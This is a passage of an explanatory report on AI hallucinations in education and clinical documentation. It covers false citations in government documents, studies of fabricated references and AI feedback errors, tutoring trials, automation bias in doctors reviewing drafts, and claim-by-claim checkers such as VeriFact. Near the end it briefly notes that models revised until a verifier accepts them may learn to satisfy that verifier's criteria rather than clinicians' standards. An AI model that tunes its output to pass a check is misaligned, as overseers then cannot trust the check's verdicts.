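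After a change of government, the education department described the false citations as AI-generated and "unacceptable". It also hinted that they came from inside the government, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The department planned to publish a corrected version in the new year.

The Education Accord cost the province more than $755,000. Even so, a spokesperson for the new premier said the government was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. False citations then turned up in a second provincial document, a ten-year health workforce plan by the consulting firm Deloitte. One cited a paper on the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally that was never published. The government promised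 strict review of its use of AI, according to CTV News.

Readers use citations to find the evidence for a claim, and in at least 15 places in the Accord there was none to find. The false citations do not make its recommendations wrong. Several may be sensible and may have come from consulting teachers and students. The health plan's invented paper is more worrying because cost-effectiveness is a question of fact. A minister who accepted the citation would think someone had measured the costs of local recruitment, when the source offered no such measurement.

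Searching for a paper's title is enough to find out whether it exists, but finding out whether it supports a claim takes more work. Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) checked for both problems in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*. They gave GPT-5 203 questions from an American exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons and asked for an answer, a brief reason and one supporting reference for each. They then looked up the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the right ones. They counted a reference as hallucinated if it did not exist or did not support the claim.

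Half of the references for wrong answers were hallucinated, and so were 15.9% of those for right answers. Singh and Chandrasekhar report an overall rate of 33%, but half of their sample consisted of wrong answers, while only 22% of GPT-5's answers were wrong. Weighting the two groups by their real share gives an estimate for the whole exam:

(159 × 15.9% + 44 × 50%) / 203 ≈ 23%

This is still nearly one reference in four. Singh and Chandrasekhar cite earlier studies in which ChatGPT fabricated 29% to 47% of references, though those studies used older models and different definitions. They found the highest rate for clinical guidelines (5 of 12), but their breakdown by source type accounts for only 19 of the 29 hallucinated references. A single reviewer checked the references, and the August 2025 test used a model that newer ones have since replaced.

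The results also show that references are a poor guide for students judging whether an answer is correct. About one in six of the correct answers checked had a bad reference, and half of the wrong answers had a good one.

It is harder to measure how often such references reach submitted essays, because markers find them only by looking them up. Checking an essay with 20 references takes much longer than skimming it, and markers have to read the source to notice that a real reference does not support the claim.

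### Training health professionals

A medical or pharmacy student who learns something false from a chatbot may later give a patient the wrong treatment, without using the chatbot again or doubting what they learned. Few studies have measured this risk. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) searched research published up to July 2026 and included 21 works. Only five were empirical, and the only one of these about support for learning did not involve real learners.

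Models now make few mistakes on standard textbook knowledge. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. A student who asks about a common disease will therefore usually get a correct answer. Models' explanations have also improved. When GPT-4 took a Taiwanese licensing exam in traditional Chinese medicine, a reviewer found wrong explanations for 69 of its 209 correct answers, according to *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations*. When GPT-5 took the orthopaedic test, Singh and Chandrasekhar checked 44 of its correct answers and found that the reasoning in 42 fully matched the official explanation. GPT-5 is newer, and the text that models learn from contains far more about orthopaedics than about traditional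 Chinese medicine, which may account for part of the difference.

Feedback on students' own answers is less reliable. Stephenson, Morrigan and colleagues (2026) tested such feedback in *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, on a course in Brighton for physician associates, who treat patients under a doctor's supervision. Twenty students each answered four short questions about medicines. A customised version of ChatGPT marked the answers using the course's marking scheme and official information on the 100 drugs the course covered. A teacher then reviewed all 20 feedback files before the students saw them.

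The teacher released 12 files unchanged and corrected eight. Four corrections were major, meaning that the error was unsafe, seriously misleading or important to what the question was meant to teach. In most of the major errors, the model omitted a dangerous side effect or a reason not to give the drug. In some cases it accepted a wrong assumption in the student's answer and based its feedback on it. In another case it misidentified the ingredients of a combination inhaler. The minor errors included overly generous marks.

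Official drug information was therefore not enough to prevent serious errors, and the omissions fit the pattern in the NOHARM study of advice to doctors. Chance alone could have made the rate of four in 20 much higher or lower, and a single teacher decided which errors were major. The study used models from the GPT-4 family, so current models may do better.

Checking the feedback used up much of the time saved. The model took 34 seconds per student and the teacher would have taken 508, hence the claim that AI was 15 times faster. Reviewing and correcting the files took another 168 seconds per student, or 56 minutes in all. The whole process took about 67 minutes, compared with 2.8 hours for marking by hand, so AI with review was about two and a half times as fast.

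Teachers also use models to write exam questions. A wrong answer key penalises students who know the right answer and teaches the wrong one to those who review their mistakes. Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026), in *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, reviewed 15 studies published up to November 2024. Experts rated GPT-4's questions about as relevant and clear as questions by human authors, and its wrong options about as plausible, but Riehm and colleagues considered the certainty of this evidence very low. Accuracy matters most, but the data allowed them to compare it only between two AI models, so the review does not establish whether AI writes questions as accurately as human authors do.

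Later work on expert-reviewed questions is encouraging. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, examinees took a 48-question mock exam on medical imaging. The AI-written questions did not differ significantly from the human ones in difficulty or in how well they separated strong from weak candidates, and examinees could not tell them apart. However, a question can perform well on these measures and still have a debatable answer.

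In *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions*, teachers at one American pharmacy school asked ChatGPT for 20 questions at a time and picked the ones that met their criteria, which included scientific accuracy. They gave about 75% of the questions they used to students without changes. This figure excludes the questions they rejected, so it does not measure what share of ChatGPT's questions were sound.

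Teachers can also have a model write practice cases about invented patients. *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records* compared expert-reviewed AI cases with real ones in a randomised trial. On a test straight after training, learners averaged 4.61 with AI cases and 4.95 with real cases. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.006 to 0.337, so the true shortfall could be zero or twice that limit. The trial therefore doesn't show whether AI cases are worse than real ones or whether they are good enough.

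Trainees cannot reliably detect hallucinations. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which medical trainees detected them with 55% accuracy, and with 44.2% accuracy in complex clinical cases. Awareness of the problem is much higher. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that 75% of surveyed students in Saudi Arabia knew that models may produce incorrect information, and 72% said they would not trust it blindly. It also cites a randomised trial in which warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong hardly changed medical students' diagnoses, because the students already gave its advice little weight.

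Telling students to be careful is therefore unlikely to help much unless they also learn how to check AI output. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, propose teaching medical students to verify it one claim at a time. This would help students catch a wrong dose or an invented trial, which they can look up, but it would do little to reveal the omissions in the pharmacology feedback.

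### A trial in which tutors checked every message

The best evidence on output checks in schools comes from a trial by Google and Eedi, a British online mathematics platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, from five secondary schools, used the platform during lessons over seven weeks. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi offered help. For 91 pupils, this was a hint written in advance for that particular wrong answer. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each session was randomly assigned either to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with a human tutor supervising.

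LearnLM's instructions contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Its task was to guide the pupil to the mistake without giving away the answer. The supervising tutor saw each draft before the pupil did and could approve, edit or replace it. Tutors were to revise a draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

The 17 tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without any change. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Few of the other changes concerned facts. In 44.3% of the edits, tutors adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone.

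The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. But they describe searching for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so they would not have counted an error in any of the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged. If 1% of those contained an error, the true total would be about 32. The 0.1% is therefore a minimum, although the tutors, experienced mathematics teachers who had the answer in front of them, probably missed few errors.

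Pupils learned at least as much with the supervised model as with a human tutor alone:

| Share of pupils who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because the pupil had to solve a new problem without help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4, so the lead could be due to chance. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. They did not test pupils months later. The trial also could not measure the effect of using LearnLM for a whole term, because the same pupil could have both kinds of session.

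The trial tested a model together with a qualified teacher who read every message, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot that a pupil uses alone. It may also overstate how well supervision would work at scale. In the trial, 82.4% of the tutors chose the ability to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. A tutor who follows more conversations has less time to check each draft, and after hundreds of good drafts may start to approve them out of habit, which is a form of automation bias.

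### Standards to check against

Mathematics suited this trial because Eedi's questions have exact answers and its staff had already worked out why pupils choose the wrong ones. The answer key served the same purpose as a drug label or a patient's record in medicine. The researchers say the results offer limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature.

Even in mathematics, an answer key covers only part of what a tutor writes. It can confirm that the result is 12 but not that the explanation is sound, and in the statistics feedback the problem was often in the explanation. A marking scheme lists what a good answer must contain, so it can also reveal omissions. The curriculum sets the topics and the level, and the explanation of division by limits would not fit them, although its mathematics is correct.

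For much of the rest, the standard is a teacher's judgment. The tutors in the Eedi trial judged pace and tone by asking themselves whether they would send the message, without using a checklist. Medicine uses expert panels in a similar way, but in teaching usually only one teacher decides and nobody measures whether another would agree.

No standard can settle some questions, such as why the Roman Republic fell. A program can check the dates and quotations in an answer and whether the cited books exist, but it cannot check the interpretation. A teacher can still judge whether the answer presents a disputed view as settled. A student who asks a general chatbot at home has no teacher to do this, and often no textbook to compare the answer with.

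### Rules for educational products

England has detailed standards for AI products in schools, but they do not set a level of accuracy. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (updated January 2026) is mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. Suppliers should test their products with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test new versions before release. Products should consistently perform as intended, and suppliers should back any claims about them with robust and transparent evidence.

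Other parts of the guidance relate indirectly to false information. Products should not flatter users, mislead them or show "unjustified confidence". They should record prompts and responses, which would let a school trace an error. Products for learners should, by default, begin with hints and show the full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt.

The rule on hints is meant to stop pupils from relying on the software instead of thinking for themselves. It also makes them less likely to copy a wrong solution, because they have to try first. But the product then has to assess their attempts, and it may confirm a wrong answer or reject a right one.

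The guidance gives no maximum error rate, set of test questions or method for counting errors. A supplier could therefore meet the testing standard with a large or small trial, and a school would struggle to compare two products. By contrast, the standards on harmful content and pupils' wellbeing are specific, and include alerts for staff and time limits that pupils cannot bypass. The department is working with the University of Oxford on an online resource to illustrate the standards, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites examples of what they might mean in practice.

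The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates uses according to their risk. Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or course, or which one a person is assigned to
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
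- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Providers of high-risk systems must ensure that they achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people.

The list of high-risk uses does not include tutoring content, so a chatbot that explains photosynthesis is not a high-risk system merely because a pupil uses it, even if the explanation is wrong. A tutoring program that grades pupils' answers and uses the grades to choose their next exercises probably does fall under the second item. A company that offers both functions could therefore have to document the accuracy of its marking but not of its explanations, although a pupil can learn something false from either.

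## Why human reviewers miss invented content

Hospitals, software companies and lawmakers mostly rely on a professional to check each output for errors before anyone uses it. Nurses in the Taiwanese hospitals had to confirm every handover note, doctors sign the notes that scribes draft, and some statutes now require a similar review. This safeguard works only if the reviewer notices the errors. When researchers planted errors in drafts and advice, doctors missed many of them.

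One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, so it predates language models. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

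### Comparing a draft with a memory or a source

A reader can spot the misspelling "penicilin" without knowing anything about the patient. But if a note contains the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and the patient has no allergies, the reader has to remember the consultation or look in the record to catch the error. The sentence is well formed, and many medical notes contain similar ones.

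A doctor reading a summary of an unfamiliar patient's chart cannot check it against memories of a consultation. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, point out that such a reader may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a model's error. The review *For the record* notes that omissions may be even harder to find.

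Comparing a draft with its source also takes time. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes a simulation at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, in which two AI scribes drafted 44 notes from acted consultations. The drafts contained 127 errors, most often omissions, and physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. At that pace, a doctor with 20 notes a day would need almost an hour and a half to correct them. Primary care doctors also receive almost 50 messages from patients each day.

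People defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Reviewers may therefore check the summary of a long chart less carefully than a short note, even though a model has more opportunities to make mistakes in the summary.

Fluent wording may make invented content harder to catch, since a confident sentence can suggest more certainty than the output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it found tested it directly. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors who accepted the wrong heart diagnosis were reading a computer's label, not a well-written paragraph.

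### Doctors editing drafted messages and summaries

In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors. One had a typing error in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and the fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

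Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing four errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four. At least 65% missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty messages without edits. Only five noticed the problem with a message about a sick child. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

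At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the misspelt medicine too, although they could have caught it without consulting a record. This suggests that many of them were not reading closely enough to catch either misspellings or invented facts. The test included only one typing error, so it doesn't show that the two are equally hard to notice.

Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations from earlier research. One is complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully when it is usually right. Another is that people who expect a particular diagnosis find it harder to consider others. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other. It also used fictitious patients, and a doctor who knew the child might have been more alert.

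In a study at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, residents (doctors in training) edited summaries of real hospital stays, some written by physicians and others by a language model. The pilot covered 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The residents changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physicians' summaries, but the senior doctors who then reviewed them found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries.

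Small, Austrian and O'Donnell report that the AI summaries were at least as complete, concise and cohesive as the physicians' summaries, and the overall scores did not differ significantly. Good drafts need fewer edits, so the low editing rate does not by itself show that the residents were careless. But the extra inaccuracies show that their review failed to remove content the model had invented.

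Human reviewers can be much better at catching speech recognition errors than invented content. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be partly because a misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, which a reader notices without checking anything.

### Doctors given wrong advice

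A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis has to judge its reasoning as well as its facts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this task in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

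Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points.

Physicians were free to ignore the model, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

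Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

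Errors were far more common in these experiments than serious errors are in ordinary drafts. They affected three in ten of the later mammogram suggestions, half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan and four of the 18 messages. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians found a serious error in about one scribe draft in 20. Doctors may be less alert when errors are that rare, but they may also be more careful with real patients than with invented ones. Catch rates in real clinics could therefore be lower or higher than in the experiments.

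### When doctors with AI do better

Advice from a model can make doctors more accurate overall, despite automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians answering questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used a language model. They changed roughly 110 of 736 answers from wrong to right and roughly 22 from right to wrong.

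The balance depends on how often the advice is right when the doctor is wrong:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where the doctor is wrong and the advice is right × share of that advice adopted) − (share of cases where the doctor is right and the advice is wrong × share of that advice adopted)

In the trial in Pakistan, the researchers increased the second term by planting errors in half of one group's cases. A good model makes this term small, so doctors can benefit from the model even if they are poor at spotting its errors. Doctors also lose some of the possible benefit by rejecting good advice. The 46 physicians adopted correct advice in only 64.3% of the cases where their own answer was wrong.

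Doctors who use a language model can still do worse than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores of the 50 participants as 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. The doctors evidently did not use much of what the model could have given them.

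In the NOHARM study, the doctors' and the model's recommendations combined would have scored higher than either set alone, but the doctors used only some of the model's. In the Nairobi clinics, where AI reduced clinicians' errors, the software commented on plans the clinicians had already made. They could compare its advice with their own plan, but a clinician who starts with a finished draft may never form an independent opinion.

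Studies suggest larger benefits when a model is combined with training in AI or built into a collaborative way of working, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

### Better drafts and less careful readers

If 5% of drafts contain errors and reviewers catch 60% of those drafts, 2% of all drafts are sent out with errors (5% × 40%). If a new model lowers the share of drafts with errors to 1%, but reviewers, who now see few errors, catch only 30% of those drafts, 0.7% of all drafts are sent out with errors (1% × 70%).

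| Drafts that are wrong | Share of wrong drafts caught | All drafts that go out wrong | Errors caught per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2.0% | 30 |
| 4% | 40% | 2.4% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% | 3 |
| 1% | 0% | 1.0% | 0 |

Patients are better off with the much better model, even if nobody reads the drafts. A small improvement can leave patients worse off, as in the second row, where drafts improve slightly but reviewers become much less careful. A hospital that measured only the model's error rate would count that change as progress.

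The last column helps explain why reviewers relax. If a reviewer spends one minute on each draft, catching an error takes 33 minutes of reading in the first row and more than five and a half hours in the third. Few people can stay alert for that long between errors. The number of drafts also matters, because if the better model leads a hospital to use three times as many, 0.7% of the new total is slightly more than 2% of the original total.

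These rates are only illustrative. The doctors in the message experiment caught about a third of the errors. At that rate, if 5% of drafts contained an error, about 3.3% of all drafts would be sent with one.

### Links to the source

The most direct way to help reviewers is to make it faster to compare a summary with its source. After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note. Parambath and colleagues tested a similar design, in which clicking any sentence of a summary opens the source note at the matching sentence. The 46 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Two of the three researchers worked for Abstractive Health, which makes summarising software.

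The test did not measure whether participants caught more errors. They liked being able to check only the statements that mattered to them, but a reader may never check an invented detail that looks routine. The links also depend on similarity of meaning. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, compares the lists and classes a sentence as verified if its best match scores at least 0.70 out of 1. "The patient has diabetes" and "The patient does not have diabetes" are similar enough that a false sentence might pass, though a reader who opened the link would see the contradiction.

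*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports a trial at Duke University in which 20 clinicians and other staff completed 200 tasks, half with the patient record alone and half with Scout, a tool that searches the record and cites a source for each claim. The average time per task fell from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes with Scout. Senior physicians rated the finished work without knowing whether Scout had been used. Accuracy with Scout was no worse than without it, within the margin the researchers had set of half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers had told participants to verify Scout's answers, which clinicians may do less often in practice. Everyone who used Scout also had its source links, so the trial cannot show how much the links contributed.

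Citations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who were right resisted incorrect advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation, but only 35% with one. Physicians who were wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one.

These figures imply that citations help only when the model is right often enough. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, one of them is right, and the model is right with probability q. A citation then improves the outcome on average if

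0.43 × q > 0.57 × (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 57%. (The 0.43 is the rise from 34% to 77%, and the 0.57 is the fall from 92% to 35%.) The researchers did not add citations at random, so answers with good citations may have been more persuasive in other ways. A citation to the medical literature also differs from a link to the patient's own record, which can settle whether the patient has an allergy.

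### Warnings about doubtful passages

Biro and Ratwani suggest that software highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medicine names. Software can also warn readers when a particular answer is likely to be wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning for each case. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

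This is the strongest evidence here that a change of design can reduce automation bias. The trial combined two warnings, so it does not show which one worked. It may also have made the task easier for the three models than it would be in practice, because people had inserted the errors and there was no reason to expect the models to make the same ones. When a model makes its own mistake, another model may make the same one and approve it.

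False alarms are a further problem. An automated judge flagged some of Scout's claims as errors, but when people checked a subset by hand, they found that the patient's chart supported most of them. Reviewers who find that most warnings are wrong may stop looking at them. A highlighter that misses an error could also do harm if readers skip the unmarked text.

### Planted test errors

A hospital could measure its reviewers' vigilance by occasionally inserting an error into a draft and recording whether the reviewer catches it. Airport X-ray systems similarly project images of fake weapons onto pictures of real bags. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would encounter errors more often.

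The experiments on messages and diagnoses show that planted errors can measure vigilance, but they did not test whether planting errors improves it. Measuring one doctor's vigilance would take many planted errors. If a doctor caught six of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way from chance alone. A hospital could measure a whole department's catch rate more precisely by pooling its doctors' results.

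The software would also have to remove each planted error before the draft reached the record. Relying on reviewers to do this would be unsafe, as the London diabetes case shows.

Edit rates are an easier but cruder measure. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign of falling vigilance. Comparisons between doctors could mislead because edit rates vary by specialty. In the team's pilot, the median share of words changed was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine. A fall in one doctor's rate would be more informative, but it could also mean the software had improved.

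### Whether sign-off improves checking

A required signature or attestation, which Ontario's auditors recommended for scribes, shows who approved an output. Doctors in the message experiment had to approve each reply before sending it, but they still sent most of the errors. None of the studies described here compared reviewers who had to attest with reviewers who did not, so they don't show whether attesting makes people read more carefully.

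Some indirect evidence suggests that accountability matters. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers reported putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details. Their notes also required more complex reasoning, which may explain the extra effort instead. But these clinicians could realistically expect someone to read the note later and object to a mistake. Doctors are under much less pressure when they tick a box 20 times a day and nobody examines the result.

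Sign-off assigns responsibility. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) quotes guidance from Australia's health-safety commission that responsibility for the accuracy of scribe notes "remains with the clinician". In the same guidance, the commission warns that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias. Bala, an analyst at a medical billing company, argues that practices must schedule time for review rather than fill the time saved with more patients.

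Holding the signing doctor responsible for errors lets a patient harmed by a false entry know whom to ask about it, and gives the doctor a reason to refuse an unreliable tool. Some clinicians already use AI scribes only for the sections of a note they trust them to write. But signing a note doesn't give the doctor more time to check it or an easier way to find errors. If the doctor alone is responsible for missed errors, the hospital has less reason to schedule time for checking, and the vendor has less reason to improve the drafts.

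## Checking each output against a clinical standard

Software can do part of the comparison that reviewers have little time for. The most common method splits a draft into single claims and compares each one with the patient's record, a guideline or a drug label before anyone relies on the draft. Other methods test whether a model gives the same answer twice, or use the model for conversation and fixed rules for the clinical decision.

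### One discharge summary, step by step

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built at Stanford and shows its results for one patient, a 77-year-old man who came to hospital with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. A language model produced a one-paragraph summary of the notes from his stay. According to one sentence in the summary, he needed a breathing tube and drugs to raise his blood pressure because of worsening septic shock.

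VeriFact first has a language model split the paragraph into short statements that must each be either true or false. This paragraph produced 30, including at least two from the sentence about septic shock. Splitting that sentence matters because only half of it was right. He did need the drugs, but the reason given for the breathing tube was wrong.

The program has already split the patient's notes in the same way and stored the pieces in a database. For each statement, it searches for pieces with a similar meaning or the same words, ranks them and keeps the best matches as evidence, up to 50 in the tests. For the statement about the breathing tube, it found nursing notes recording that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure and removed it shortly after he returned to intensive care.

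Next, a language model compares the statement with these entries and chooses one of three labels: supported, not supported or not addressed. "Not supported" covers contradictions and statements that are only partly right. In the example, VeriFact labelled 27 statements as supported. It labelled the reason for the breathing tube as not supported, and the statement about vomiting as not addressed. It also labelled a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) as not supported. Its explanation was that the retrieved notes did not mention the condition, so "not addressed" would have fitted better.

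*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tells the model to treat certainty as part of each claim when checking a summary against the record. If the record raises pneumonia as a possibility and the summary states it as fact, the claim counts as contradicted. The model must also ignore its own medical knowledge, so a plausible detail missing from the record counts as not addressed.

VeriFact stops there, but a full checker would also apply fixed rules for doses, interactions and allergies. Suppose the summary had ended with an instruction to take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day. The notes might not mention ibuprofen, so comparing the instruction with them would not show whether it was safe. A rule that checked only the maximum daily dose would find nothing wrong. But the man had acute kidney failure, which ibuprofen can worsen. Ordinary software can catch this by looking the drug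 up in a table of medicines to avoid in kidney failure. Other tables would cover his allergies and his other medicines.

The last step is to decide what happens to each statement. A hospital might handle four of them like this:

| Statement | What the notes or rules show | Action |
|---|---|---|
| He had a history of chronic lung disease | Nurses and doctors both recorded it | Pass |
| He needed a breathing tube because of septic shock | Nurses recorded that it was for a procedure | Correct, then check again |
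| He had been vomiting | No entry found | Refer to a person |
| He should take ibuprofen (hypothetical) | The kidney rule forbids it | Block |

The vomiting goes to a person because the software cannot tell an invention from something true that nobody wrote down.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and other physicians settled the disagreements. The 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this, about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the 30 statements in the example, and few hospitals could spare that much time for every summary.

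On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with the final human labels for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims, while clinicians agreed with one another for 84.7% and 88.5%, respectively. This comparison favors VeriFact, because a label settled by several people contains less random error than one person's, so almost any competent rater would agree more often with the settled label. Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician is therefore too generous. High agreement is also easy to reach when most statements are true, and a program that approved every statement would have scored 90% on the example summary.

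A checker's performance on false statements matters more, but the clinicians disagreed about these. When at least one of them marked a statement as not supported, their agreement fell to about a third. Nobody can measure a checker precisely on cases where the experts disagree.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes. Even with the two negative labels merged, agreement was about 79%. The same problem would arise when a doctor corrects an AI draft from memory of a bedside conversation. The checker could flag the correction because it is not in the record yet.

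Models can also make mistakes when they split a text into claims. In one case, a summary listed several tests and several conditions they had ruled out, and the model mismatched them, claiming that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye. *FactEHR* compares how models split 2,168 clinical notes and reports large differences, with Llama-3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. If a model leaves out a false statement when splitting, the judge never checks it. Checking one long note against another can also take more than 500 calls to a model, according to *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026).

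Some systems limit what the language model does. *DOSSIER* turns a claim into a database query, so the patient's records never go to a language model and a doctor can inspect the rows it returns. This should work better for claims about blood results or prescriptions than for claims about what a patient meant. *VERGE* (2026), which looks for symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer in clinical notes, uses language models to examine the evidence but a fixed rule to decide what passes. A finding passes only if text in the note supports it and a second check confirms that it is clinically valid, for example that a family history of cancer concerns a relative. A symptom marked absent passes unless a search finds text indicating that the patient has it. Everything else goes back for revision.

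Revision can fix many faults before a person sees the draft. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a model wrote notes for 250 consultations and revised each one until a verifier accepted it or it reached the round limit. The verifier accepted 98.4% of GPT-4.1's notes within three rounds, and 75.2% of those from a small model that can run on a clinic's own device. Allowing the small model five rounds raised its acceptance rate to 83.2% and cut critical hallucinations from 13 to 6. Each round typically took 60 to 90 seconds.

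The verifier accepted only 32.4% of the dataset's reference notes, although they were on average about as factually accurate as the AI notes. The reference notes were much less complete, at 82.5% compared with 95% or more for the AI notes, which probably explains most of the rejections. A high acceptance rate therefore shows that a model has learned to meet a particular verifier's criteria, which may differ from a clinician's.

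### What a flag is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes contain a fabrication. A checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the clean notes. It flags 135 notes, of which 40 contain a fabrication and 95 are clean. Of the 865 notes it passes, 10 contain a fabrication.

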